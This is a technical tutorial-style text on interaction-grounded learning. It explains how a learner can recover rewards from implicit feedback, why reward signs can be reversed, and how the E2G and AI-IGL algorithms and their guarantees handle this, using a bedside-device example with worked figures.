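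Inverse reinforcement learning also has a sign problem, but an assumption about the expert usually hides it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour p(R). For any planner p, they define the opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). A person with reward −R and planner −p then behaves exactly like the original person, because −p(−R) = p(R). For example, someone who reaches for water on every hot afternoon may like water and choose well, or dislike it and choose as badly as possible.

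We dismiss the second description because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but we didn't learn it by watching the person reach for the water. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the reversed description, because it is about as simple as the original. Likewise, the mirror patient at the bedside takes no more words to describe than the original patient.

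An expert's planner has the same role here as the patient's habits of gesture. In both cases, an unknown rule turns an unknown reward into something visible, and reversing both the rule and the reward leaves the visible result unchanged. "People pursue what they like" is a plausible default assumption about a planner, but "a raised hand means yes" is only a convention, and there isn't even a convention for interpreting a film of someone's brain activity.

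### Would anyone notice?

One might object that, in practice, a nurse would stop a reversed device within a day, because it would keep offering the lamp through a hot afternoon while the patient got thirstier.

At a bedside this is probably right, but the device would detect nothing wrong. While it offers only the lamp, it films raised hands after 20% of offers on hot afternoons and 27% at night, and tapping fingers after the rest. Because it interprets tapping as "yes", it counts about 76% of its offers as successes. That figure would fall to about 28% if it switched to water on hot afternoons and a blanket at night. For the mirror patient, offering only the lamp really would work well.

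The nurse can see the mistake because she knows something about the patient's wishes that doesn't depend on the gestures. Suppose she hands over a glass of water and the patient drinks it eagerly, so she is sure it was welcome. The camera films a raised hand. A raised hand after a welcome offer has probability 0.9 in the original world and 0.2 in the mirror world, so this event favours the original world by 4.5 to 1. Three such events favour it by about 91 to 1.

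Even with a sensor for the glass, the device would still need the nurse's knowledge. The feedback y would then consist of the gesture and the water level, and the proof of the sign symmetry applies unchanged to this larger y. In the new mirror world, the patient drinks the water she didn't want and leaves the water she did. That is absurd only to someone who already knows how thirst works. Likewise, if the patient's gestures become more violent while the lamp keeps coming, a person sees frustration, but the films are equally consistent with growing delight.

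To break the symmetry, someone has to know that a particular policy is good, or that it is bad. Xie and colleagues point out that it doesn't help to know that a policy's reward is either 0 or 1 without knowing which. A policy with a value of one half doesn't help either, because its value stays the same when the reward is replaced by its opposite.

How quickly anyone would notice therefore depends on who is watching and what they already understand. No one plays the nurse's role for a recommender system. If the system interprets its signals backwards and shows people articles they dislike, some might stay longer and click more while looking for something better. An operator who takes long visits as a sign of satisfaction would think the system was improving. The operator would eventually realize the mistake when people cancelled their subscriptions, because the operator knows what a cancellation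 means.

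## Feedback that depends on the reward alone

Xie and colleagues' 2021 theory assumes full conditional independence, meaning that the context and the action influence the feedback only through the reward. In the bedside example, this assumption made the share of raised hands rise linearly with the probability that an offer is welcome. The same holds for any other measurement the device might take from its films, so it can start comparing policies before it has identified the right measurement.

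### From true reward to decoded reward

For any reward decoder ψ, let ψ₁ be its average output when the reward is 1 and ψ₀ its average output when the reward is 0, and let Δψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀.

1. In context x, action a earns a reward of 1 with probability R(x, a). The decoder's average output is therefore E[ψ(y) | x, a] = R(x, a) · E[ψ(y) | x, a, r = 1] + (1 − R(x, a)) · E[ψ(y) | x, a, r = 0].
2. Under full conditional independence, the two averages on the right don't change with x or a. They are simply ψ₁ and ψ₀.
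3. Collecting terms gives E[ψ(y) | x, a] = ψ₀ + Δψ · R(x, a).
4. Averaging over the contexts and over the actions of a policy π gives its decoded value, V(π, ψ) = ψ₀ + Δψ · V(π).

Suppose ψ(y) is the height of the patient's hand, on a scale from 0 (on the mattress) to 1 (as high as she can reach). If the average height is 0.6 after welcome offers and 0.3 after unwelcome ones, then Δψ = 0.3. On hot afternoons the device measures an average height of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 for water and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 for music. Height is a crude measure of whether she is pleased, but the device would still use it to rank all policies correctly, because every policy π has a decoded value of 0.3 + 0.3 · V(π), which increases with V(π).

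If the device instead measures how fast she taps her fingers, and she taps faster after unwelcome offers, Δψ is negative and the ranking is exactly reversed. If she taps equally fast after welcome and unwelcome offers, Δψ is zero and all policies get the same score. Under full conditional independence, the only other possible outcome is a correct ranking, so a decoder cannot rank some policies correctly and others backwards.

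The smaller Δψ is in magnitude, the more data the device needs. Two policies whose values differ by 0.1 have decoded values 0.07 apart if Δψ is 0.7, but only 0.007 apart if Δψ is 0.07. If the scores have a similar amount of scatter in both cases, detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

All of this requires the decoder to see only the feedback. A decoder that also saw the action could score every offer of water as 1, whatever the patient did, and always offering water would then look like a perfect policy. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, tested both kinds of decoder with their own method. In recognising handwritten digits, their learner reached 81.6% accuracy when the decoder saw only the feedback and 62.5% when it also saw the context and the action.

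The assumption also restricts what the camera can film. If the picture shows daylight, the feedback depends on the time of day even for a fixed reward, and step 2 fails. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for many applications, including recommender systems.

### What the straight line leaves open

The device can measure decoded values, but it can't convert them into rewards because ψ₀ and Δψ are unknown. Suppose it offers the patient tea and juice many times each, and she raises her hand after 30% of the offers of tea and 70% of the offers of juice. Even given that a raised hand is a good sign, all four patients below fit those figures.

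| Patient | Raises hand after welcome offers | Raises hand after unwelcome offers | Tea welcome | Juice welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gestures | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Unreliable gestures | 70% | 30% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sometimes misses a "yes" | 70% | 0% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Sometimes gives a false "yes" | 100% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Between these extremes, the figures are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.43 for tea and from 0.57 to 1 for juice. More rounds would not narrow either range.

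This doesn't affect which drink to offer, but it matters when the reward has to be weighed against something else. Suppose there is no juice left, and disturbing the patient is as bad as 0.2 of a welcome offer is good. The device should then offer tea to the patient with clear gestures, who welcomes it 30% of the time, but not to the one with unreliable gestures, who never welcomes it.

Statisticians who work with mislabelled data use the same straight line in reverse. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) covers the case of two labels that are each flipped with a known probability. Its correction divides by one minus the sum of the two probabilities. The original patient fails to raise her hand after 10% of welcome offers and raises it by mistake after 20% of unwelcome ones, so the divisor is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. This equals Δψ for a decoder that scores a raised hand as 1 and tapping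 fingers as 0. She raises her hand after 76% of offers of water, so someone who knew the error rates could recover the true reward as (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.8. The device, however, has no labelled examples from which to learn those rates.

### An objective with two peaks

Since the decoder and the policy are both unknown, Xie and colleagues (2021) look for them together. They use a baseline policy π_bad, which is known in advance to earn little, and choose the policy and decoder that maximise the difference

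J(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

Both terms are averages of decoder outputs, so the learner can estimate them from its data. Substituting the straight line shows what it is really maximising. The two ψ₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ.

Without the baseline, the learner could get the highest possible score with a decoder that outputs 1 for every film. With the baseline, that decoder's J is zero because Δψ = 0. To make J large, the learner needs a decoder whose outputs differ a lot between the two rewards, and a policy whose value is far from the baseline's.

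A product is also positive when both factors are negative. The learner can therefore get a good score from a policy worse than the baseline, if it combines that policy with a decoder that reads every signal backwards. This is how the sign symmetry appears in the objective, and it produces two peaks. Write V(π_worst) for the lowest value of any policy, and suppose the most informative decoder has Δψ = D. If the learner can also use the opposite of that decoder, the heights are

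- correct peak: D · (V(π\*) − V(π_bad)),
- reversed peak: D · (V(π_bad) − V(π_worst)).

For example, suppose the learner has to name the digit in a picture, and one of the ten possible answers is correct. The feedback reveals without error whether the learner's answer was right, so D = 1. The best policy has value 1, the worst has value 0, and guessing at random has value 0.1. With random guessing as the baseline, the correct peak is 0.9 and the reversed peak is 0.1, so a learner that finds the highest point of J has found the best policy.

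With only two possible answers, random guessing has value 0.5, and both peaks are 0.5.

| Possible answers, one correct | Value of random guessing | Correct peak | Reversed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When exactly one of two answers is correct, swapping a policy's answers changes its value from V to 1 − V. The best and worst policies are therefore equally far from 0.5, and comparing them with a random baseline can never show which is which. This tie remains however common each answer is and however noisy the feedback is. The later condition of Zhang and colleagues, that the expected rewards of the K actions must add up to less than K/2, also fails here, because both the sum and K/2 equal 1.

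A learner with two possible answers needs a different baseline. If it must decide whether scans show a disease, and its designer knows that only about one patient in ten is ill, declaring everyone ill is a suitable bad policy. Its value is 0.1, and the peaks are again 0.9 and 0.1.

### How bad the baseline has to be

The 2021 paper has an identifiability assumption to make sure that the correct peak is the higher one. It combines a requirement on the decoder class, which must contain a decoder that separates the feedback after the two rewards well, with a requirement that the baseline be bad enough. In the notation used here, it is enough that

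D · (V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) > V(π_bad).

The left-hand side is the correct peak. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the reversed peak, because no policy has a value below 0 and no decoder has a Δψ below −1. The inequality therefore guarantees that the correct peak is higher than the reversed one, whatever other decoders the class contains.

It is stricter than necessary when the learner can use the opposite of every decoder, which designers can easily arrange by adding 1 − ψ to the class for each ψ. Xie and colleagues did so in 2022 and noted that this at most doubles the size of the class. D then appears in both peaks and cancels from the comparison. The correct peak is higher exactly when

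V(π\*) + V(π_worst) > 2 · V(π_bad),

or in other words when the baseline is closer in value to the worst policy than to the best.

The bedside device shows the difference. Its best policy has value 0.75, its worst has value 0.05, and offering items at random has value 0.3. Suppose the patient's gestures become a little less reliable, and she raises her hand after 85% of welcome offers and 25% of unwelcome ones. D falls to 0.6. The correct peak is then 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 0.27, which is below V(π_bad) = 0.3, so the stricter condition fails. The learner would still choose correctly, because the reversed peak is only 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.15.

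Less technical accounts describe the requirement as *rare rewards*. *Learning personalized reward functions with interaction grounded learning (IGL)* (AIhub, 2023) explains it with the dog Lassie, who should rarely like an action chosen at random. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes the earlier work as needing a binary reward that is rare under a known reference policy.

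That is a good rule of thumb, but it can mislead when even the best policy earns little. Suppose the best policy pleases a patient 40% of the time, random offers please her 30% of the time, and the worst policy never does. Rewards are rare, yet the correct peak is 0.1 · D and the reversed one is 0.3 · D, so a learner that maximised J would settle on the items she likes least.

Unreliable gestures cause a related problem. Knowing that most random offers are unwelcome rules out the original patient's exact mirror image, who would welcome 70% of them, but not a patient who never raises her hand after a welcome offer and raises it after 76% of unwelcome ones. To produce the same films as the original patient, she would have to welcome the lamp with probability 0.74 on hot afternoons and never welcome water on those afternoons. She likes the items in the opposite order, but most random offers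 are unwelcome to her too, since she welcomes only 46% of them.

Comparing random offers with the best and worst policies does rule her out. In her world those policies have values of about 0.69 and 0.05, so random offers are closer to the best policy, whereas in the original world they are closer to the worst. Under full conditional independence, any two worlds with the same data have values related by V′ = c + d · V, where d is negative if the ranking is reversed. The constant c cancels from V(π\*) + V(π_worst) − 2 · V(π_bad), and a negative d changes the expression's sign. Knowing that the baseline is closer to the worst policy therefore excludes every reversed world, without any knowledge of the noise.

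Zhang and colleagues also assume perfect decodability, so they can use the simpler fact about the sum of the rewards. A patient who reacts to 24% of unwelcome offers exactly as she does to welcome ones violates that assumption.

The choice between these two kinds of fact also affects algorithms. Hu and colleagues first learn a decoder without regard to its sign, then choose whichever of ψ and 1 − ψ gives the data-collecting policy a decoded value below 0.5. Suppose a patient raises her hand after 90% of welcome offers and 40% of unwelcome ones, and therefore after 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of random offers. If the decoder scores a raised hand as 1, this rule would discard it and keep the reversed one. Comparing the peaks, 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, would still give the right answer.

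### How E2G learns

Xie and colleagues (2021) call their algorithm E2G. It turns the objective into a procedure with four steps.

1. **Explore.** The learner tries actions without yet favouring any of them, for example by choosing uniformly at random, and stores the triples (x, a, y).
2. **Estimate.** For each candidate policy and decoder, it estimates V(π, ψ) from the stored rounds. It doesn't have to run the policy for this. If the learner explored uniformly, it can take the rounds in which the policy would have chosen the same action, and average the decoder's outputs over those. It estimates V(π_bad, ψ) from the same data.
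3. **Search.** It picks the policy and decoder with the largest difference between the two estimates.
4. **Exploit.** It follows the chosen policy.

We assume the bedside device has explored for so long that its estimates are exact. The baseline is making offers at random. The device considers two decoders, one that counts raised hands as successes and one that counts tapping fingers.

| What counts as success | Policy | Policy's decoded value | Baseline's decoded value | J |
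|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised hand | Water on hot afternoons, blanket at night | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.315 |
| Raised hand | Always lamp | 0.235 | 0.41 | −0.175 |
| Tapping fingers | Always lamp | 0.765 | 0.59 | 0.175 |
| Tapping fingers | Water on hot afternoons, blanket at night | 0.275 | 0.59 | −0.315 |

The top row wins, even though the third row has the highest decoded value. A device that ignored the baseline and looked for the policy with the most apparent successes would have chosen the lamp.

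With real films there are too many decoders to list, so the learner trains the policy and the decoder jointly. If the decoder is held fixed, its outputs serve as rewards, and finding the policy is an ordinary contextual bandit problem.

If the policy is fixed, the learner has two sets of films, one from the policy and one from the baseline. Both sets mix reactions to welcome and unwelcome offers, but in different proportions, and the decoder should give high scores to one set and low scores to the other. This problem is well known in research on mislabelled data. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) studies the case where two sets of examples both contain positives and negatives. A classifier can learn to tell the sets apart by minimising the *balanced error*, which is the average of its error rates on the two sets. The classifier with the lowest balanced error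 on this task also has the lowest balanced error at telling positives from negatives. Training it doesn't require knowing the proportions in either set.

For a decoder that outputs only 0 or 1, the balanced error on the two piles is (1 − J)/2, so maximising J is the same as minimising the balanced error. The result also requires that the set treated as positive contain more positives. If it doesn't, the classifier's labels have to be flipped. For the device, this means the policy must be better than the baseline, which is not known at the start.

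Minimising the ordinary error rate takes more information. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), it can be done if one knows the proportion of positives in each set and in the test data. These proportions correspond to the true values of the two policies, which the device cannot determine because the scale and offset are unknown.

### Why early results may point the wrong way

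Because the estimates are never exact, the learner can confuse the two peaks if it has too little data. In the table above, the peaks are 0.315 and 0.175. Suppose the device has made only 40 random offers, spread evenly over the items and the two times of day. Ten of them agree with the best policy, and ten agree with always offering the lamp. If the device had to choose between those two policies, each with its matching decoder, it would pick the lamp policy about one time in six. After 400 offers, the chance of that mistake would be roughly one in a thousand.

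This kind of mistake is worse than those of an ordinary bandit learner with little data, which may settle for a mediocre policy but has no systematic reason to choose the worst one. Here, an unlucky sample can reverse the whole ranking, and the device then does worse than if it had kept offering things at random.

The batch guarantee, which applies to a fixed set of n stored rounds, accounts for this. Suppose every estimate of J is within ε of its true value and the peaks are more than 2ε apart.

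1. The pair that the learner chooses, (π̂, ψ̂), has an estimated J at least as high as the correct peak's estimate. Its true J is therefore at most 2ε below the correct peak.
2. That is above the reversed peak, so π̂ is better than the baseline and Δψ̂ is positive.
3. Since Δψ̂ is at most D, we have D · (V(π̂) − V(π_bad)) ≥ D · (V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) − 2ε.
4. Dividing by D gives V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/D.

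The error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It grows with the number of actions, because fewer of the random rounds then agree with any given policy. It also grows slowly with the number of policies and decoders under consideration. Once n is large enough to separate the peaks, the learned policy approaches the best one at the rate 1/(D√n). For smaller n, there is no guarantee. Xie and colleagues make the same point about their 2022 algorithm, which is guaranteed to learn in the right direction only after it has enough data to break the symmetry.

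For the bedside device, an error of ε = 0.05 is small enough, because 2ε = 0.1 is less than the gap of 0.14. The policy then loses at most 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 per round. With an error of 0.08, the theorem doesn't exclude the lamp, because 2ε = 0.16 is more than the gap.

The regret bound of T^(2/3) comes from dividing T rounds between exploring and exploiting. Suppose that the learner explores for N rounds. It may lose up to one reward in each of them, and afterwards it loses about 1/√N in each of the remaining rounds. Ignoring constants, the total is at most

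N + T/√N.

If the learner explores too briefly, it follows a poor policy for a long time, but exploring too long wastes rounds. With N = T^(2/3), the two terms are equal and their total also grows like T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the learner would explore for about 10,000 and later lose about another 10,000 in reward because of the remaining errors in its policy. The bound applies only if T is large enough for this exploration to separate the two peaks.

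In their later work on feedback that varies between people, Zhang and colleagues analyse two algorithms, one that stops exploring after a fixed time and one that keeps adjusting how often it tries each action. Their bound is T^(2/3) for both, so continuing to learn during exploitation does not improve the bound.

### The digit experiment

Xie and colleagues tested E2G in 2021 on pictures of handwritten digits. In each round the learner saw a digit and guessed which one it was. As feedback, it received a random picture of a 1 if the guess was right and a random picture of a 0 if it was wrong. The learner was not told what either picture meant. Full conditional independence holds because the choice of feedback picture depends only on whether the guess was correct.

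Hu and colleagues report that after training on 60,000 examples, E2G averaged 82.2% accuracy on this task over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Random guessing would score 10%.

The task is easy, though. Under random guessing, about nine in ten feedback pictures are zeros, and zeros and ones look very different. A learner could have sorted the pictures into two groups by appearance and assumed that the smaller group meant "correct". The experiment therefore confirms that E2G can find the right peak, but it provides little evidence about cases where grouping fails, like the ten worlds described earlier.

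In one slightly harder variation of the task, Hu and colleagues replaced 10% of the feedback pictures with letters, a "t" after a correct guess and an "f" after a wrong one. E2G's accuracy dropped to 25.0%, while their own method, which uses mutual information to enforce the independence assumption, reached 71.0%.

The theory gives no reason for such a collapse. The letters depend only on the reward, so full conditional independence still holds, and they carry as much information as the digits. Even a decoder that gave every letter a score of 0.5 would have Δψ = 0.9, with a correct peak of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a reversed peak of 0.09. Hu and colleagues attribute E2G's failures to noise that makes the feedback after right and wrong guesses look alike. That fits some of their other variations, in which a wrong guess can also produce a 1, but the letters used here, "t" and "f", are not hard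 to tell apart.

The training is a more likely cause. The guarantees assume that the learner finds the highest point of J, but in practice it adjusts two neural networks at once and may get stuck well below either peak. Hu and colleagues suspect that joint training and unlucky starting values explain the large variation in their results, and they mention that Xie and colleagues reported the same difficulty.

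## Feedback that also contains the action

Brain–computer interfaces inspired much of the work on IGL, but they seldom satisfy full conditional independence. Xie and colleagues explained why in 2022 with a number-guessing task. A person thinks of a number, a machine displays its guess, and a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner records the person's brain activity. The parietal cortex responds both to the number on the screen and to whether it matches the person's number. The recording mixes the two responses, so even when both guesses are wrong, the recording after a 7 differs from the recording after an 8.

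The number on the screen is the learner's action, so the feedback depends on both the action and the reward. The same is true when a machine asks a patient in a coma whether she is happy, because her brain responds partly to the question itself.

*Context conditional independence*, y ⊥ x | (a, r), allows for this. In the guessing task, it means that once we know the screen showed a 7 and that 7 was wrong, the recording must contain no further information about which number the person had in mind. The action may otherwise affect the feedback in any way.

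### The 2021 objective prefers a constant answer

Xie and colleagues show with a small arithmetic example that the 2021 method fails under this weaker assumption. The context is a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The learner answers with a number from the same range, and the reward is 1 if the two match. The feedback is

y = (a + r) mod 10,

which is the last digit of a + r. After the answer 4, the feedback is 5 if the answer was right and 4 if it was wrong. Anyone who knows this rule and remembers the answer can read off the reward without error.

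The 2021 method chooses the policy π and decoder ψ that maximize J, the policy's decoded value minus that of a bad baseline. The decoder takes only y as input. Here the baseline answers at random.

1. The best policy is always right, so its feedback is always one more than its answer. Since all ten answers are equally common, so are all ten feedback digits.
2. The random baseline also produces all ten digits equally often.
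3. Every decoder therefore gives the two policies the same average score, and the best policy has J = 0 whatever the decoder.
4. A policy that always answers 1 is right in one round out of ten. It gets the feedback 2 in that round and 1 in the other nine.
5. A decoder that counts "y equals 1" as a success gives this constant policy a score of 0.9 and the baseline a score of 0.1, so J = 0.8.

In the last step, Xie and colleagues use the decoder "y equals 2" and report J = 0.9, which assumes that the constant answer is right every time. But the feedback is 2 in only one round out of ten under both the constant policy and the baseline, so J is 0 with that decoder. The example works with "y equals 1", and their conclusion stands. The highest J that any pair can reach is 0.8, and no policy that reaches it is right more than one time in five.

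Giving the decoder the action as input doesn't solve the problem. The best policy with an exact decoder then has J = 0.9, but the constant policy also has J = 0.9 with a decoder that counts every answer of 1 as a success.

### An offset, a slope and a sign for each action

Under full conditional independence, the average decoded reward was a straight-line function of the true one, with the same line for every action. Under context conditional independence, each action has its own line:

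E[ψ(y, a) | x, a] = ψ₀(a) + Δ(a) · R(x, a).

Each action a now has its own offset ψ₀(a) and slope Δ(a), defined as before. The bedside device can still compare afternoons with nights for a single item if the sign of that item's slope is known. Comparing water with music is harder, because their offsets and slopes may be unrelated.

Feedback alone allows many interpretations. The patient might raise her hand to accept a drink or to shield her eyes from a lamp she doesn't want. Earlier, exchanging the reward with its opposite reversed everything at once, but here each item can be reversed separately. K actions therefore allow 2^K possible combinations of signs, or 16 for the four items at the bedside and 1,024 for ten digits.

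Getting a single sign wrong can make the policy much worse. Suppose the device has learned everything correctly except the decoder for music, which it has reversed. It will estimate that music is welcome 70% of the time on hot afternoons and 90% of the time at night. It will therefore offer music at night, when the patient wants it only 10% of the time, and the policy's value will fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

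Knowing that most random offers are unwelcome doesn't prevent this mistake. With music reversed, the device would calculate that the patient welcomes 45% of random offers, which is still less than half. Seven of the 16 combinations give a figure below half, so the learner needs a separate fact for each action.

Even when all the signs are right, unequal slopes can put the actions in the wrong order. The patient who likes to conduct raised her hand equally often for water and for music on hot afternoons, although she wanted water much more. Suppose she now reaches for the cup a little more often, so that she raises her hand after only 40% of welcome offers of water. She still raises it after all welcome offers of music and after 20% of unwelcome offers of either.

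| Item, hot afternoon | Welcome | Slope | Raised hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 80% | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 36% |
| Music | 30% | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% |

Both slopes are positive, so a raised hand is a good sign for both items, but the device would play music to a thirsty patient. More films wouldn't help, because a different patient could produce the same figures. If she welcomed water 36% of the time and music 44% of the time, and raised her hand after every welcome offer and no others, music would be the right choice for her. Both patients satisfy context conditional independence, so knowing the correct signs isn't enough to identify even the best policy.

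This is why Xie and colleagues assume perfect decodability, which means that for each action, some decoder in the learner's class has a slope of exactly 1. Since a decoder's output lies between 0 and 1, such a decoder must always output 1 after a reward of 1 and 0 after a reward of 0. With an offset of 0 and a slope of 1 for every action, the average decoded reward for each action is R(x, a), so the device can compare items directly.

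They acknowledge that the assumption looks unreasonably strong, but point out that it allows the reward to vary by chance. The patient may want water on some hot afternoons and not on others, provided that each film shows without doubt whether she wanted it that time. The conducting patient's gestures leave doubt, so the theorem doesn't cover her unless the camera also records something more reliable, such as her face.

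### Learning to decode one action

The learner still has to find the decoder. Xie and colleagues treat each action as a separate problem, using only the rounds in which the learner took that action. In each round where the device offered water, for example, it has two clues to the hidden reward, the context x (a hot afternoon) and the feedback y (the film). It can train two functions, a *reward predictor* f(x) that guesses the reward from the context and a decoder ψ(y) that guesses it from the film. If both are any good, their guesses should tend to agree.

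Agreement alone is a poor goal, because two functions that always output 0 agree perfectly. The learner therefore also makes up false rounds by pairing the context of one offer of water with the film of another. The two functions should agree on real rounds and disagree on false ones. Training a model to tell real pairs from artificial ones in this way is called *contrastive learning*. As Xie and colleagues define it, the quantity to minimise for one action is

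L(f, ψ) = E[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] over real rounds − E[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] over false rounds.

The formula simplifies in three steps.

1. Expand both squares. The averages of f(x)² and ψ(y)² are the same for real and false rounds, because shuffling changes only which context goes with which film. These terms cancel.
2. What remains is −2 times the average of f(x)ψ(y) over real rounds, plus 2 times the same average over false rounds. In the false rounds x and y are independent, so the second average is E[f(x)] · E[ψ(y)].
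3. Therefore L(f, ψ) = −2 · (E[f(x)ψ(y)] − E[f(x)] · E[ψ(y)]), which is −2 times the *covariance* of f(x) and ψ(y). Minimising L means finding the predictor and decoder with the largest covariance.

The independence assumption links this covariance to the reward. Let ρ be the average reward of the action in these rounds, f₁ and f₀ the predictor's average outputs in rounds with a reward of 1 and of 0, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ the same averages for the decoder. Once the action and the reward are fixed, the context and the film are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

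E[f(x)ψ(y)] = ρ · f₁ψ₁ + (1 − ρ) · f₀ψ₀.

The separate averages are E[f(x)] = ρf₁ + (1 − ρ)f₀ and E[ψ(y)] = ρψ₁ + (1 − ρ)ψ₀. Subtracting their product leaves

Cov(f, ψ) = ρ(1 − ρ) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The context and the film are related only through the hidden reward, so f and ψ can vary together only because of the reward. To maximize the product, the learner needs the decoder with the largest difference between ψ₁ and ψ₀. Under perfect decodability, only an exact decoder or its exact opposite reaches a difference of 1 in size.

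In the example of water at the bedside, suppose the predictor outputs 1 on hot afternoons and 0 at night, and offers are split equally between the two. The patient welcomes water 80% of the time on hot afternoons and 30% of the time at night, so ρ = 0.55. Of the welcome offers, 73% were made on hot afternoons, compared with 22% of the unwelcome ones. With an exact decoder, the covariance is 0.55 × 0.45 × (0.727 − 0.222) × 1 = 0.125. If the decoder instead sorted the films by a random movement of the curtain, the covariance would be 0.

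The method also works on the two examples where simpler methods failed. In the arithmetic example, among rounds with the answer 1, the feedback is 2 when the context is 1 and is 1 otherwise. The predictor "x equals 1" and the decoder "y equals 2" therefore have a covariance of 0.09, the highest possible. In the example with ten worlds, where clustering failed, the feedback after the answer "7" in world 3 is a picture of a 3 exactly when the context is a 7, so the learner finds the right decoder there too.

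### Actions whose reward never varies

If the patient wants tea 60% of the time regardless of the hour, the context doesn't help predict whether an offer of tea is welcome. Then f₁ = f₀ for every predictor, and the covariance is 0 for every decoder. The films might show a smile after 60% of the offers and a frown after the rest, but the learner has no basis for sorting them by smiles rather than by the curtain.

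The same expression can be written as Cov(f, ψ) = Cov(f, R) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀). If the predictor is the expected reward R(x, a) and the decoder is exact, the covariance equals the variance of R(x, a) across contexts. In general, then, the learner learns from an action only to the extent that its expected reward varies across contexts.

This is a drawback of the weaker assumption. Under full conditional independence, the device could learn to read the patient's expression from offers of water and then apply what it had learned to tea. Here it can't, because she might react differently to tea. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on conversations has a similar limit. If all the final actions in some situation earn the same reward, the feedback can't reveal that reward, so they assume that the learner already knows it.

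### Fixing the signs one at a time

Reversing both the predictor and the decoder leaves the covariance unchanged, so the covariance doesn't determine whether the learner has found the exact decoder for an action or its opposite. Xie and colleagues resolve this with a baseline policy for each action. The action's average reward when the baseline takes it, ρ_base, must differ from one half by at least a margin η, and someone must know whether it is above or below one half.

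If ρ_base is known to be below one half, the learner can detect a reversed decoder by averaging its decoded rewards over the same rounds. The average is ρ_base if the decoder is exact and 1 − ρ_base if it is reversed, so when the average is above one half, the learner replaces ψ with 1 − ψ.

The simplest baseline is to act at random. This is suitable if every constant policy earns less than one half, but in the bedside case, one constant policy earns at least that much.

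| Item | Baseline | Average reward of the item | Distance from ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Random offers | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Music | Random offers | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Blanket | Random offers | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Water | Random offers | 0.55 | On the wrong side |
| Water | Water offered only at night | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A device that assumed that most random offers of water are unwelcome would always learn the reversed decoder for water. It would estimate that the patient wants water 20% of the time on hot afternoons, and would play her music instead, which she wants 30% of the time. If a nurse knows that the patient seldom wants water at night, the designer can avoid this by using the last row. Knowing that she usually wants water on hot afternoons would work just as well, since the learner could then reverse the decoder when the average came out below one half.

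This requirement is hard to meet in some applications. With ten actions, the designer needs ten such facts, although a single general fact, such as "no answer is right more than half the time", can provide them all.

### AI-IGL and its guarantee

The whole algorithm is called *action-inclusive IGL* (AI-IGL).

1. Collect rounds by acting uniformly at random, and store the triples (x, a, y).
2. For each action, find the predictor and decoder with the largest covariance in the rounds with that action.
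3. For each action, average the decoded reward over the baseline's choices, and reverse the decoder if the average is on the wrong side of one half.
4. Replace the missing reward in each stored round with the output of the decoder for that round's action.
5. Train a policy on the completed rounds with an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm.

The predictors are needed only to find the decoders, and the learner discards them after the second step.

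An implementation of the second step must take the averages within the rounds for one action, as in the derivation above. The printed formula averages over all the stored rounds and counts those with other actions as zeros. Read literally, it favours a predictor and a decoder that output 1 for everything. With ten actions, this useless pair would score 0.09, whereas the correct pair in the arithmetic example would score 0.0099.

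The theorem for AI-IGL has two parts. Let n be the number of stored rounds. The first part says how many rounds the learner needs in order to get all the signs right with high probability:

n ≥ C · K³d / min(ηs, Kc)².

Given that many rounds, the second part limits how far the learned policy π̂ can fall short of the best one:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ C · √(K³d/n) / s + ε.

C stands for constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The other terms have the following meanings.

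| Term | Meaning | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| K | Number of actions | 4 |
| d | Size of the search, which for finite classes grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors and decoders | Depends on the model |
| s | Gap f₁ − f₀ for the best predictor, for whichever action has the smallest gap | 0.31, for music |
| η | Distance of the baseline's reward from ½, for whichever action is closest | 0.10, for the blanket |
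| c | Lowest probability with which a baseline takes its action | 0.25 |
| ε | Error that the bandit algorithm would make even if it saw the rewards | Shrinks like 1/√n |

The factor K³ has two sources. Each action gets only about n/K rounds, so the learner's estimate of each covariance is off by about √(K/n). The proof then divides this error by ρ(1 − ρ) · s to get the error in the decoder. When one of K answers is right, ρ(1 − ρ) is about 1/K, so dividing by it multiplies the error by about K, which gives √(K³/n).

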